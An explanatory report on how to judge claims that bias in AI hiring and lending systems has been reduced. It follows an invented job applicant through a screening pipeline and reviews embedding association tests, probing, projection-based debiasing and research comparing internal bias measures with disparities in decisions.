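# How to judge whether bias mitigation in a deployed AI system has worked

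## What is measured, from the model to the person affected

Bias mitigation is any change to an AI system's data, training, internal representations, outputs or surrounding procedure that is intended to reduce bias. The bias concerns protected groups, which are people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. Employers, lenders, public agencies and advertisers use AI systems to help decide whom to interview, lend to, investigate or show a job advertisement, and the makers of these systems often announce that they have reduced bias. Such a claim can refer to a statistical pattern inside the model, a gap between groups in the decisions, or the jobs and loans that people end up with. Any of these can change without the others changing, so anyone judging the claim needs to know which one the makers measured.

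### One application, step by step

Elena is an invented applicant to a graduate scheme that receives 10,000 applications for 100 places. The proportions come from an example in the *Key findings* on automated recruitment from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Elena first answers a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the country. Recruiters call these "kill questions" because a fixed rule rejects anyone who gives a wrong answer, without any analysis of the candidate. She passes, and her CV goes to a model.

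In her case it is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to occur in a given place. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that the hiring platform Talenteria says it uses such a model, OpenAI's ChatGPT, in the initial screening of candidates. Developers usually adapt a general model before using it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as old CVs with the ratings recruiters gave them. Instruction tuning is further training on written instructions paired with good responses, so that the model follows requests in ordinary language.

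The model calculates with numbers, so the software splits Elena's CV into short pieces of text and assigns each piece a list of numbers. The model then recalculates these lists many times, each time mixing in information from the surrounding text, so the numbers for "captain" come to depend on whether "football team" or "cargo ship" appears nearby. The final list is the model's representation of the CV.

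The model computes a score from the representation. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) describes a design for fine-tuned models in which a single last layer does this. For a score, the layer computes a weighted sum, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the representation, *w* is a list of weights set in training, and *b* is a constant. (An instruction-tuned chat model would instead write out a rating as text.) Commercial products present the result in a simple form. Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, rates a candidate's fit for a job between zero and five, according to *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026). Elena gets 3.8 on a scale like that.

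Her employer has set the cut-off at 4.0. According to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), high scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while applicants below the threshold may be rejected before a recruiter looks at their applications. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that employers who thought of the software as an aid to human judgment were in practice using it to make decisions on its own. This happens in Elena's case. A recruiter reads the applications above the cut-off and a manager interviews some of those candidates, but neither of them sees her application, and she does not get the job.

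Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, represent the same chain with variables. *A* is the protected trait, *X* the person's other features, *R* the score, *D* the decision and *Y* the outcome. During training, *R* does not influence *D*. After deployment it does, and *Y* comes after *D*, so the effect on people cannot be determined from the scores alone. Their example is a public employment office that predicts who will stay out of work for a long time. Given identical scores, one office might offer training places to the people at highest risk, while another might regard them as hopeless cases and withhold training.

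Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) also point out, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, that the people who build a prediction model and the people who make the decisions often work in different departments or companies. A bank considering a loan, for instance, weighs the predicted chance of repayment together with the interest rate and its business strategy. They conclude that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe the whole decision system, not the prediction model. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) leaves more room for judging the prediction by itself. It separates the question of whether errors fall evenly across groups from the question of whether the resulting distribution of resources is just. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem. A vendor can check for uneven errors without the employer's help, but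 whether those errors harm Elena depends on a cut-off that the vendor may not control.

### Three levels of measurement

An auditor can take measurements at three points along this chain. An **internal association** is a statistical link inside the model between a group and a trait or role, such as a representation in which women's names lie closer to words for care than to words for engineering. A **decision disparity** is a difference between groups in the system's decisions or errors, such as in the share of women and of men who clear the cut-off. The **downstream outcome** is what happens to people as a result, which for Elena is whether she gets a job.

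Researchers call the first two intrinsic bias and extrinsic bias, but they don't use these terms uniformly. Delobelle and colleagues apply "intrinsic" to bias in the general model and "extrinsic" to bias that arises in fine-tuning for a task. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) note in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* that other researchers reserve "intrinsic" for bias in the representations themselves. The term "downstream" can also mislead. In machine learning, a downstream task is whatever job developers adapt a general model to do. It may be a laboratory exercise, such as guessing people's professions from their biographies, that has no effect on anyone's employment. A "downstream" result in a technical paper is therefore usually evidence about the system's outputs, and seldom about its effects on people.

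Elena's case shows how each level can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose the 10,000 applicants are half women and half men, and recruiters have time to read 600 applications. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Internal association | Women and men who clear the cut-off | Women and men who get a job | Elena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | Present | 4% and 8% | 30 and 70 | Rejected at 3.8 |
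| Engineers edit the representations | Removed | 4% and 8% | 30 and 70 | Rejected at 3.8 |
| Employer lowers the cut-off to 3.7 | Present | 9% and 11% | 30 and 70 | Clears the cut-off, but nobody reads her CV |
| Recruiters review near misses by hand | Present | 4% and 8% | 36 and 64 | Hired |

The engineers edit the representations to remove a link between women and low technical skill, but this may not help Elena. Her score is a weighted sum, so if the weights *w* give no importance to the part of *h* that the engineers removed, her score stays the same. A two-year career break may have lowered it, and that break remains in both the CV and the representation. If career breaks are more common among women in the applicant pool, a gap between the sexes also persists. Scantamburlo and colleagues make the related point that withholding the protected trait from a model is a naive remedy when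 the remaining information predicts that trait.

Lowering the cut-off doesn't change the model. It lets through 1,000 people instead of 600, and the additional 400 include more women than men. Men had been twice as likely as women to clear the cut-off, but now 11% of men and 9% of women do. Recruiters, however, still work down the list from the highest score and stop at the 600th application, so they read the same applications and hire the same people. Two auditors could both say they had measured "the decision", but the one who counted people above the cut-off would report a large improvement, while the one who counted people whose applications were read would report none.

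The review of near misses, by contrast, changes who is interviewed in a way that no test of the model would detect. The software assigns the same scores and applies the same cut-off, so its logs show the same disparity as before. A recruiter then looks at the rejected applications just below the cut-off, finds Elena's career break irrelevant, and invites her to an interview. Since there are still 100 places, the six additional women take places that would otherwise have gone to men.

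Even a comparison of scores can miss a disparity in decisions. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) examine the common case where an employer ranks candidates and takes only the top few. If three women each score 3 and three men score 1, 3 and 5, both groups average 3, so comparing average scores would show no bias. But if there is only one interview to give, it goes to a man. With many interviews the difference might shrink or disappear, so the disparity depends on how scarce the opportunity is as well as on the model.

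A favourable decision can also lead to a bad outcome. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) gives the example of a loan, which benefits a borrower who can repay and harms one who later defaults. Two groups could have identical approval rates while one ends up with far more bad debt. Hiring has milder versions of the same problem, since an interview may not lead to an offer and a job may last three weeks. An auditor has to choose how far to follow people after the decision, and one who stops at the decision should have some reason to think that a favourable decision is good for those who receive it.

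### Four places to intervene

Mitigation can act on the data, on the training, on the representations or on the outputs. (A change of procedure, like the review of near misses, acts outside the model altogether.)

Developers can start by changing the data the model learns from. If the old ratings come from years in which the firm hired few women for technical posts, they might add a copy of each CV with the name and pronouns changed from a man's to a woman's, or the reverse. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists adding balanced examples and filtering out biased text as the typical methods at this stage. Neither method corrects an unfair rating, and a copied CV that keeps its old rating may carry that unfairness into the new data.

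During training, developers usually reduce bias by changing the objective, the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. They can add a penalty that grows as the gap between women's and men's scores widens. They can also use adversarial training, which *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes, in which a second model predicts the protected trait from the main model's representations and training adjusts those representations so that the prediction fails.

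Engineers can also edit the representations of a trained model. They look for a direction in the numbers along which women's CVs differ from men's, and subtract it whenever the model processes a new application. Gallegos and colleagues classify this technique as pre-processing, along with changes to the data. This report treats it separately because it directly changes the representations used to measure internal association.

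Finally, the employer or the vendor can leave the score unchanged and change how it is used. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention separate cut-offs for different groups. Elena would pass if the cut-off were 3.7 for women and 4.0 for men. Whether the law allows this is a separate question. If the output is text, software can detect and replace a harmful word before anyone reads the sentence.

The evidence that mitigation worked may have to come from a different place than where the mitigation acts. If engineers edit a model's representations and then find that the representations have changed, they know only that the edit took effect. Elena's employer still has to count who clears the cut-off, and somebody has to find out who was hired.

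### Stereotypes and denied opportunities

What an auditor should measure also depends on the kind of harm at stake. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses a now-standard distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm, most familiar as stereotyping, arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

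Elena could suffer either harm without the other. She was rejected because her score missed a cut-off, and no one wrote anything about women. Suppose instead that she had scored 4.2, and that the software had also written the recruiter a summary that called her "supportive" and a man with the same record "a natural leader". Both would get an interview, so she would lose no opportunity at this stage. But the summary would still contain a stereotype, and a recruiter who reads hundreds like it may come to believe it. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) identifies the harm as this effect on people's beliefs and attitudes about a group, and through them on the group's standing in society.

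Decision disparities and downstream outcomes can show denied opportunity. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) stresses that allocational harm concerns a real-world outcome, and a decision disparity is usually the closest evidence of one that an auditor can observe from the system itself. Internal associations are only a warning sign of stereotyping. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines representational harm as the real-world effect of something a system does, such as producing a demeaning sentence. On that definition, a link between "woman" and "supportive" inside the model has not harmed anyone if it has never affected the output. Measuring the harm itself would mean examining the summaries and, ideally, their effect on the recruiters who read them.

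Stereotypes can lead to lost opportunities, for instance if the recruiter passes over the "supportive" candidate when choosing a team leader. Blodgett and colleagues object to assuming this step. They observe that researchers often justify work on stereotypes in language models by imagined effects on the filtering of CVs, then never measure those effects. They propose treating representational harm as harmful in its own right. On that view, an edit that stops the software from describing women as "supportive" and men as "leaders" would be worth making even if it moved nobody across the cut-off, so long as the vendor did not offer it as evidence that more women would get the job.

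## Associations inside a model, and how they are removed

To remove a link between "woman" and "supportive" from a model, engineers first have to find it among the model's numbers. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers developed the standard methods for finding and removing such links, starting with word vectors, which are older and simpler than the representation of Elena's CV. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers, usually about 300. Each word in the vocabulary has only one, so "captain" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a football team or a cargo ship. A program computes a word's vector from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors.

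The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *u* · *v* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from an analogy that simple arithmetic on such vectors produces. The vectors came from Google News articles, which one might have expected to contain fairly little gender bias.

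### The Word Embedding Association Test

A set of word vectors is also called a word embedding. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in their 2017 paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that compares how quickly people pair different concepts, but used cosines between word vectors instead of reaction times.

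WEAT needs two equally long lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as technical jobs and caring jobs, and two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as male words and female words. Each target word *w* gets a score for how much closer it lies to *A* than to *B*:

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

The test statistic is the sum of these scores over *X* minus their sum over *Y*. (Some later papers, including *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), print means in place of the sums.) The effect size is

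*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words

The *p*-value is the share of all possible splits of the target words into two equal-sized lists that give a larger test statistic than the real lists do.

The following calculation uses invented cosines, with "engineer" as the only word in *X* and "nurse" as the only word in *Y*.

| Target word | "he" | "man" | "she" | "woman" | *s* |
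|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 − 0.22 = 0.10 |
| nurse | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.17 − 0.37 = −0.20 |

The test statistic is 0.10 − (−0.20) = 0.30. Both scores are 0.15 from their mean, so the standard deviation is 0.15 and the effect size is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2.

That is the highest possible effect size, but it means almost nothing here. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that one target word on each side always gives 2 or −2, however small the differences between the cosines. Longer lists make the effect size informative. If "architect", with a score of 0.02, joins "engineer", and "teacher", with 0.04, joins "nurse", the means become 0.06 and −0.08, the standard deviation is about 0.11, and the effect size falls to about 1.2. There are six ways to divide four words into two pairs,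 and one of them (engineer and teacher against architect and nurse) gives a larger statistic than the real lists. The *p*-value is therefore 1/6, which is weak evidence of any association.

In their gender tests, Caliskan and colleagues used eight words per list. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Male terms were closer to mathematics and female terms to the arts, with an effect size of 1.06. Using a related method, they found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. A high association score can therefore reflect an unequal labour market rather than a factual error, though an employer may still not want the association to influence hiring.

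The score also depends heavily on the choice of words. Ethayarajh and colleagues made "door" score as significantly more male than "curtain" by using "masculine" and "feminine" as the attribute words, and significantly more female by using "man" and "woman". They also showed that WEAT can find bias in a neutral word merely because one attribute word is more common than the other in the training text. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) describes a case in which the apparent bias against Black names was entirely an artefact, because the vectors did not separate how rare a name was from how negative it was. A vendor who reports that a WEAT score has fallen should therefore have settled the word lists before making the change.

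### Probing

A probe tests for group information without word lists. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, here a person's group, from a model's representations, without changing the model. Elena's employer could train a probe to predict the applicant's sex from the representations of 7,000 of the 10,000 CVs, then test it on the other 3,000.

Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time. Since half the applicants are women, guessing "woman" every time would be right 50% of the time, so the representations clearly contain information about sex. Other comparisons are less obvious. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from models with random weights. In experiments on single words, researchers have also given each word a random label and trained a probe on those. A probe that does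 well on random labels must have memorised the words, and complicated probes do this more readily than linear ones. (A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, like the last layer of Elena's model.)

A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information, because researchers train the probe separately and it may rely on numbers that the model's last layer ignores. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method. The probe might also have detected career breaks, which are more common among the women in the pool, rather than sex itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that even in a set-up designed to favour the concept itself, the trained probe gave some weight to other features. Low accuracy can mislead too, because a different type of classifier might find the information.

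### Removing one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender associations from finished word vectors. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. This is the gender direction, *g*, which they scaled to length 1. From the vector *w* of every word that ought to be neutral, they then subtracted the part that lies along *g*:

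*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

As a two-dimensional example, let *g* = (0.8, 0.6) be the direction from male to female, and let the vector for "nurse" be (1, 0).

- The dot product *w* · *g* is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so "nurse" leans strongly towards the female side.
- The part along *g* is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48).
- Subtracting it leaves (1, 0) − (0.64, 0.48) = (0.36, −0.48).
- The dot product of the result with *g* is 0.288 − 0.288 = 0, so the lean has gone.

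The result has length 0.6, and dividing by 0.6 gives a vector of length 1 again, (0.6, −0.8).

A further step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until every neutral word is equally similar to both. This can remove useful distinctions, since English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. It also guarantees a good score on any test that uses the equalised pairs, because *s* is zero for every neutral word if *A* and *B* contain only the two halves of such pairs.

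In two dimensions, the projection leaves a single line, but a vector of 300 numbers has 299 other directions, and gender can affect those too. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this problem indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues later proved that, under certain conditions, projection is equivalent to training on an unbiased text, but only for the word pairs that define the direction, so removing the difference between "man" and "woman" guarantees nothing about "policeman" and "policewoman".

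### Why the groups could still be recovered

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remained after debiasing. They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased word vectors and a second set, GN-GloVe, trained from scratch to concentrate gender in one number that users could drop. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and labelled the rest male or female by where they had been on the gender direction before debiasing.

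In one experiment they used a standard algorithm to sort the vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without labels. In another they trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had been male, and correlated this count with the word's original bias.

| Measure | Bolukbasi: before | Bolukbasi: after | GN-GloVe: ordinary training | GN-GloVe: debiased training |
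|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

These are the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so accuracy would probably be lower for ordinary words. The comparison with the original vectors is still fair, and it shows that most of the information remained.

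The official score had fallen because it measured a word's projection on the gender direction, which both debiasing methods defined as bias and reduced. The methods left most of the similarities between neutral words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a classifier can learn from such groupings.

Gonen and Goldberg also ran WEAT, using first names because the debiasing had handled words such as "girl" and "brother" well. The associations of male and female names with career and family, with mathematics and the arts, and with science and the arts all remained statistically significant. The same vectors could therefore pass or fail WEAT depending on whether the auditor chose words that the engineers had already dealt with. Gonen and Goldberg thought the surviving associations were more dangerous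 than those removed, because a CV classifier is more likely to discriminate through stereotypical cues than through the word "she".

### Repeated projection

Next, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which uses data to determine which directions to remove. Engineers train a linear classifier to predict the group, then project the vectors so that the classifier's weighted sum is always zero. With two groups, the formula is the one above, with *g* replaced by the classifier's weights scaled to length 1. The engineers then train a new classifier on the projected vectors, project again, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

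Removing learned directions worked much better than removing hand-picked ones. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions defined by word pairs, a linear classifier still identified the gender of words with 80.7% accuracy. With INLP, accuracy fell from 100% at the start to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. By then, the two clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found were gone, and the associations with first names were no longer significant. But the correlation between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

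A small non-linear neural network still recovered gender from the vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because they had designed INLP to protect only against linear classifiers. But the type of non-linear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used scored no better than chance on the same vectors, so an auditor who tried only that one could have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone.

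Repeated projection also removes a lot of other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) with a single projection that removes the difference between the group averages. The single projection hid group membership from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the embedding space less, although INLP did better on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

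### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure, and the paper contains a proof that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier can predict the group with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. (Convex losses include cross-entropy, a standard measure of error in training.)
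- The average representation is the same for every group.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with group membership.

A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation. If two groups have the same average representation, they also get the same average score. With a convex loss, variation within each group can't reduce the classifier's average loss.

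LEACE makes the averages coincide with a formula that engineers can compute directly, without training a series of classifiers:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average representation. *W* rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the group, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation. For two groups, this removes at most one direction. Of the many projections that satisfy the conditions, this one changes the representations least, as measured by mean squared distance. In a test on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance.

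The guarantee is exact but concerns only averages, and a cut-off can still partly separate groups whose averages are equal. In the earlier example of six interview candidates, the rule "anyone above 4 is a man, everyone else is a woman" classifies four of the six correctly, while guessing the same gender for everyone gets three. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about measures that depend on how a score ranks pairs of people.

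The guarantee does not cover non-linear classifiers. The LEACE paper conjectures that nobody can block every such classifier without damaging the representations, unless they know in detail how the data arose. The guarantee also holds only for the population as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which gender is unpredictable overall but predictable among the nurses. They tried to reduce this problem by training each round's classifier on people in a single profession. They also warn that protection depends on the training data resembling the data the system will later process, and that their method is not designed to satisfy fairness measures such as equal selection rates.

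### Methods still in use

The 2016 projection is now mainly of historical interest, but its successors are still in use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) uses LEACE as its main method on representations from large general-purpose models. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats LEACE, INLP and two related methods as special cases of a more general framework. One of the related methods, SPLINCE, keeps the guarantee against linear classifiers while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task, such as predicting a profession. Probing also remains routine. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses linear probes on otherwise unchanged models and removes 50 directions in its main experiments. It treats that number as adjustable, since removing more directions can remove more bias but also more of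 the information used for the task.

WEAT is now used mostly in research on word vectors, where *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular benchmark for bias. Newer work on erasure increasingly uses non-linear methods. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, combines erasure with the reverse operation, changing a representation to what it would have been if the person had belonged to the other group. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests non-linear erasure on biographies and tweets, and warns that it is "not a fairness guarantee", partly because a protected trait can be hard to separate from information the task requires.

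## Whether removing associations makes decisions fairer

Suppose a vendor removes a link between women and low technical skill from its model and then announces that its hiring software has become fairer. The announcement relies on an argument with several steps:

1. The model contains an association between the group and the trait.
2. The model's decisions depend on that association.
3. The score that engineers use to measure the association captures the part that the decisions depend on.
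4. Nothing later in development restores the association or produces the same gap in another way.
5. Therefore, lowering the score makes the decisions fairer.

Association tests and probes leave little doubt that models contain such associations. The other premises are harder to establish, and vendors seldom state the one about later development.

### Whether decisions depend on the association

The direct test is to change an association and see whether the output changes. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) describes such an experiment on a small language model of an older type. The model stored gender information in a small part of its input embeddings, the word vectors it starts from. When the researchers altered the bias in those vectors, the bias in a downstream task changed too, which shows that decisions can depend on an internal association.

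Removing associations does not necessarily make decisions fairer, however. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, studied models that predict people's professions from their biographies. For each profession, they compared how often the model correctly identified the women and the men who held it. They correlated this difference with the share of women in the profession. A correlation of 0 would mean that the model's errors did not follow how men and women are distributed across professions. For an ordinary fine-tuned model, the correlation was 0.76.

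In one experiment, they left the language model RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, unchanged and trained only a last layer on top of it. They balanced the training dataset by dropping biographies until each profession had as many women as men. The correlation was only 0.15, even though the representations had not changed. The last layer had learned to give little weight to the gender information, much as the weights in Elena's score might ignore part of her representation.

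Retraining a last layer that ignores an association can make the layer use it again. Orgad and colleagues tested this on models they had fully fine-tuned. They froze all but the last layer of each model, retrained that layer on the original, unbalanced biographies, and measured the disparity again. They also used a probe to measure "compression", which is higher when gender is easier to extract from the representations.

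| Data used to fine-tune the model | Compression | Disparity before retraining the last layer | Disparity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by dropping biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping biographies reduced the disparity most, but nearly all of it came back after retraining. Orgad and colleagues call this kind of debiasing superficial. That verdict depends partly on the measure, though. On a measure of how much the reliability of a given prediction differs between women and men, the same model scored 1.22 before retraining and 1.32 after, while the model trained on the original data scored above 9 both times.

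Deleting names and gendered words removed more gender information from the representations than any other method, but it barely changed the disparity in the last row. This weakens the case for internal mitigation. What the representations contain seems to matter most as a sign of what could happen later, for instance if an employer buys a model and retrains its last layer on old hiring records.

### Whether the score captures what decisions use

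Most of the evidence on this point is correlational. If an association score captures what decisions depend on, models with higher scores should show larger decision disparities. A correlation of 1 means the two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no earlier research confirming a link between bias in word embeddings and bias in the applications that use them, even though embeddings were the most common topic in research on bias in language technology. They trained word vectors with two standard algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and used WEAT to measure associations. They then altered the vectors to weaken the associations or strengthen them, which they called overbiasing, and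 measured again. This gave them a wider range of scores to compare than debiasing alone would have.

They used two methods to make these changes. One altered the training text, for example by dropping some of the sentences in which a woman is a housekeeper. The other adjusted finished vectors to move chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. They did not use the projection method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. It leaves a word's neighbours largely in place, so they expected it to change the WEAT score without changing any decisions. After each change they trained a complete system on the new vectors and measured its disparities.

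One task was coreference resolution, in which a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The manager thanked the nurse because she had stayed late", a biased program may link "she" to the nurse because of occupational stereotypes. The test compares performance on sentences that fit these stereotypes with performance on sentences that contradict them. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For this task, the researchers compared precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that the program flags) across tweets aimed at different groups.

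Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held in every condition. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report the following pattern:

- **English coreference:** a moderate positive correlation with word2vec, and none with fastText.
- **English hate speech:** for recall, a moderate positive correlation when they had moved finished vectors and a moderate negative one when they had altered the text. For precision there was none.
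- **Spanish hate speech, gender:** no positive correlation in any condition.
- **Spanish hate speech, migrants:** a positive correlation in one narrow condition, which they thought was probably noise, and negative ones elsewhere.

The Spanish work also found a flaw in an existing Spanish version of WEAT, which used words translated from English. Most of its nouns for both science and art, such as *ciencia* and *escultura*, are grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender have more similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammar, and the researchers had to write new word lists.

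Two later studies found similarly weak correlations in language models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 published models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, without debiasing any. They paired two association scores with four measures of toxicity or sentiment in the systems' outputs, for gender, race and religion. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative.

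Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, debiased seven models in three ways each, which gave them 28 models including the originals. They ranked the models on three association scores and three task measures, then used Kendall's τ to compare each association ranking with each task ranking. The nine correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.53, and only two were statistically significant.

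### What happens when the two measures match

A weak correlation may mean that associations have little influence on decisions, or that the two tests measured different associations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, argued for the second explanation. One of the word lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used linked gender to mathematics and the arts, while their coreference test used occupations such as physician and secretary.

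Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of vectors and took the word lists from the task data. For coreference, the correlations rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old lists to between 0.83 and 0.91 with the new ones. For hate speech, the new lists made little difference, and the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.33 for gender and from −0.23 to 0.24 for race.

The impressive coreference result came under unusually favourable conditions. Katô and Miyao also used the new lists to choose which words to debias or overbias, so the edits to the vectors, the WEAT score and the coreference test all concerned the same occupations. Even then, vectors with a WEAT score of 0 produced a performance gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. They advise against using WEAT as a substitute for the coreference test.

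They suggest that the tasks explain the difference. In the coreference test, the system has to work out which occupation goes with a pronoun, and WEAT measures almost the same thing. But a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so a list of hateful words captures only part of what the detector has to assess. Rating a CV is probably more like detecting hate speech, since Elena's score depends on a whole document.

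Cao and colleagues found that matching an association score to the output tests sometimes made the two correlate more strongly. They rebuilt one of their scores from 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words so that it measured toxicity, as the output tests did. For gender, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The 0.91 comes from at most 12 models, because the others were unsuitable for generating text. The correlation with errors in a toxicity detector rose only from −0.12 to 0.04.

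The text on which researchers measure an association can matter as much as the words they choose. Orgad and colleagues measured compression on the same data as the decisions and compared it with an adaptation of WEAT. In coreference, compression accounted for 78% to 84% of the variation (*R*²) in seven of their ten disparity measures, while the adapted WEAT accounted for no more than 36% in any of them. In guessing professions, compression accounted for at most 35%, which rose to 57% after they retrained the last layer.

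*Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), by two of the same researchers, re-examined that 57%. They kept the models and the decisions the same but measured compression on coreference sentences instead of biographies, and the figure fell to 2.5%. An engineer who probed a CV-rating model with a standard set of test sentences could therefore get a score that was almost useless for predicting how the model rates CVs.

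The measure of disparity can be just as unstable. Orgad and Belinkov tested one profession-guessing model on the original test data and on data with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. The correlation between the gap in precision and the share of women in each profession was 0.71 on the original data, but −0.80 or −0.89 on the balanced data, depending on the balancing method. If a disparity measure can change sign like this, a weak correlation with it does not necessarily mean the association score is flawed.

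### Whether later training restores the association

Even a well-chosen score describes a model only as it was when measured, and developers often fine-tune a model after debiasing it. Kaneko and colleagues tested three debiasing methods, and all three lowered the association scores. After fine-tuning, however, the debiased models often showed more bias than the originals in two of the three tasks, including guessing professions.

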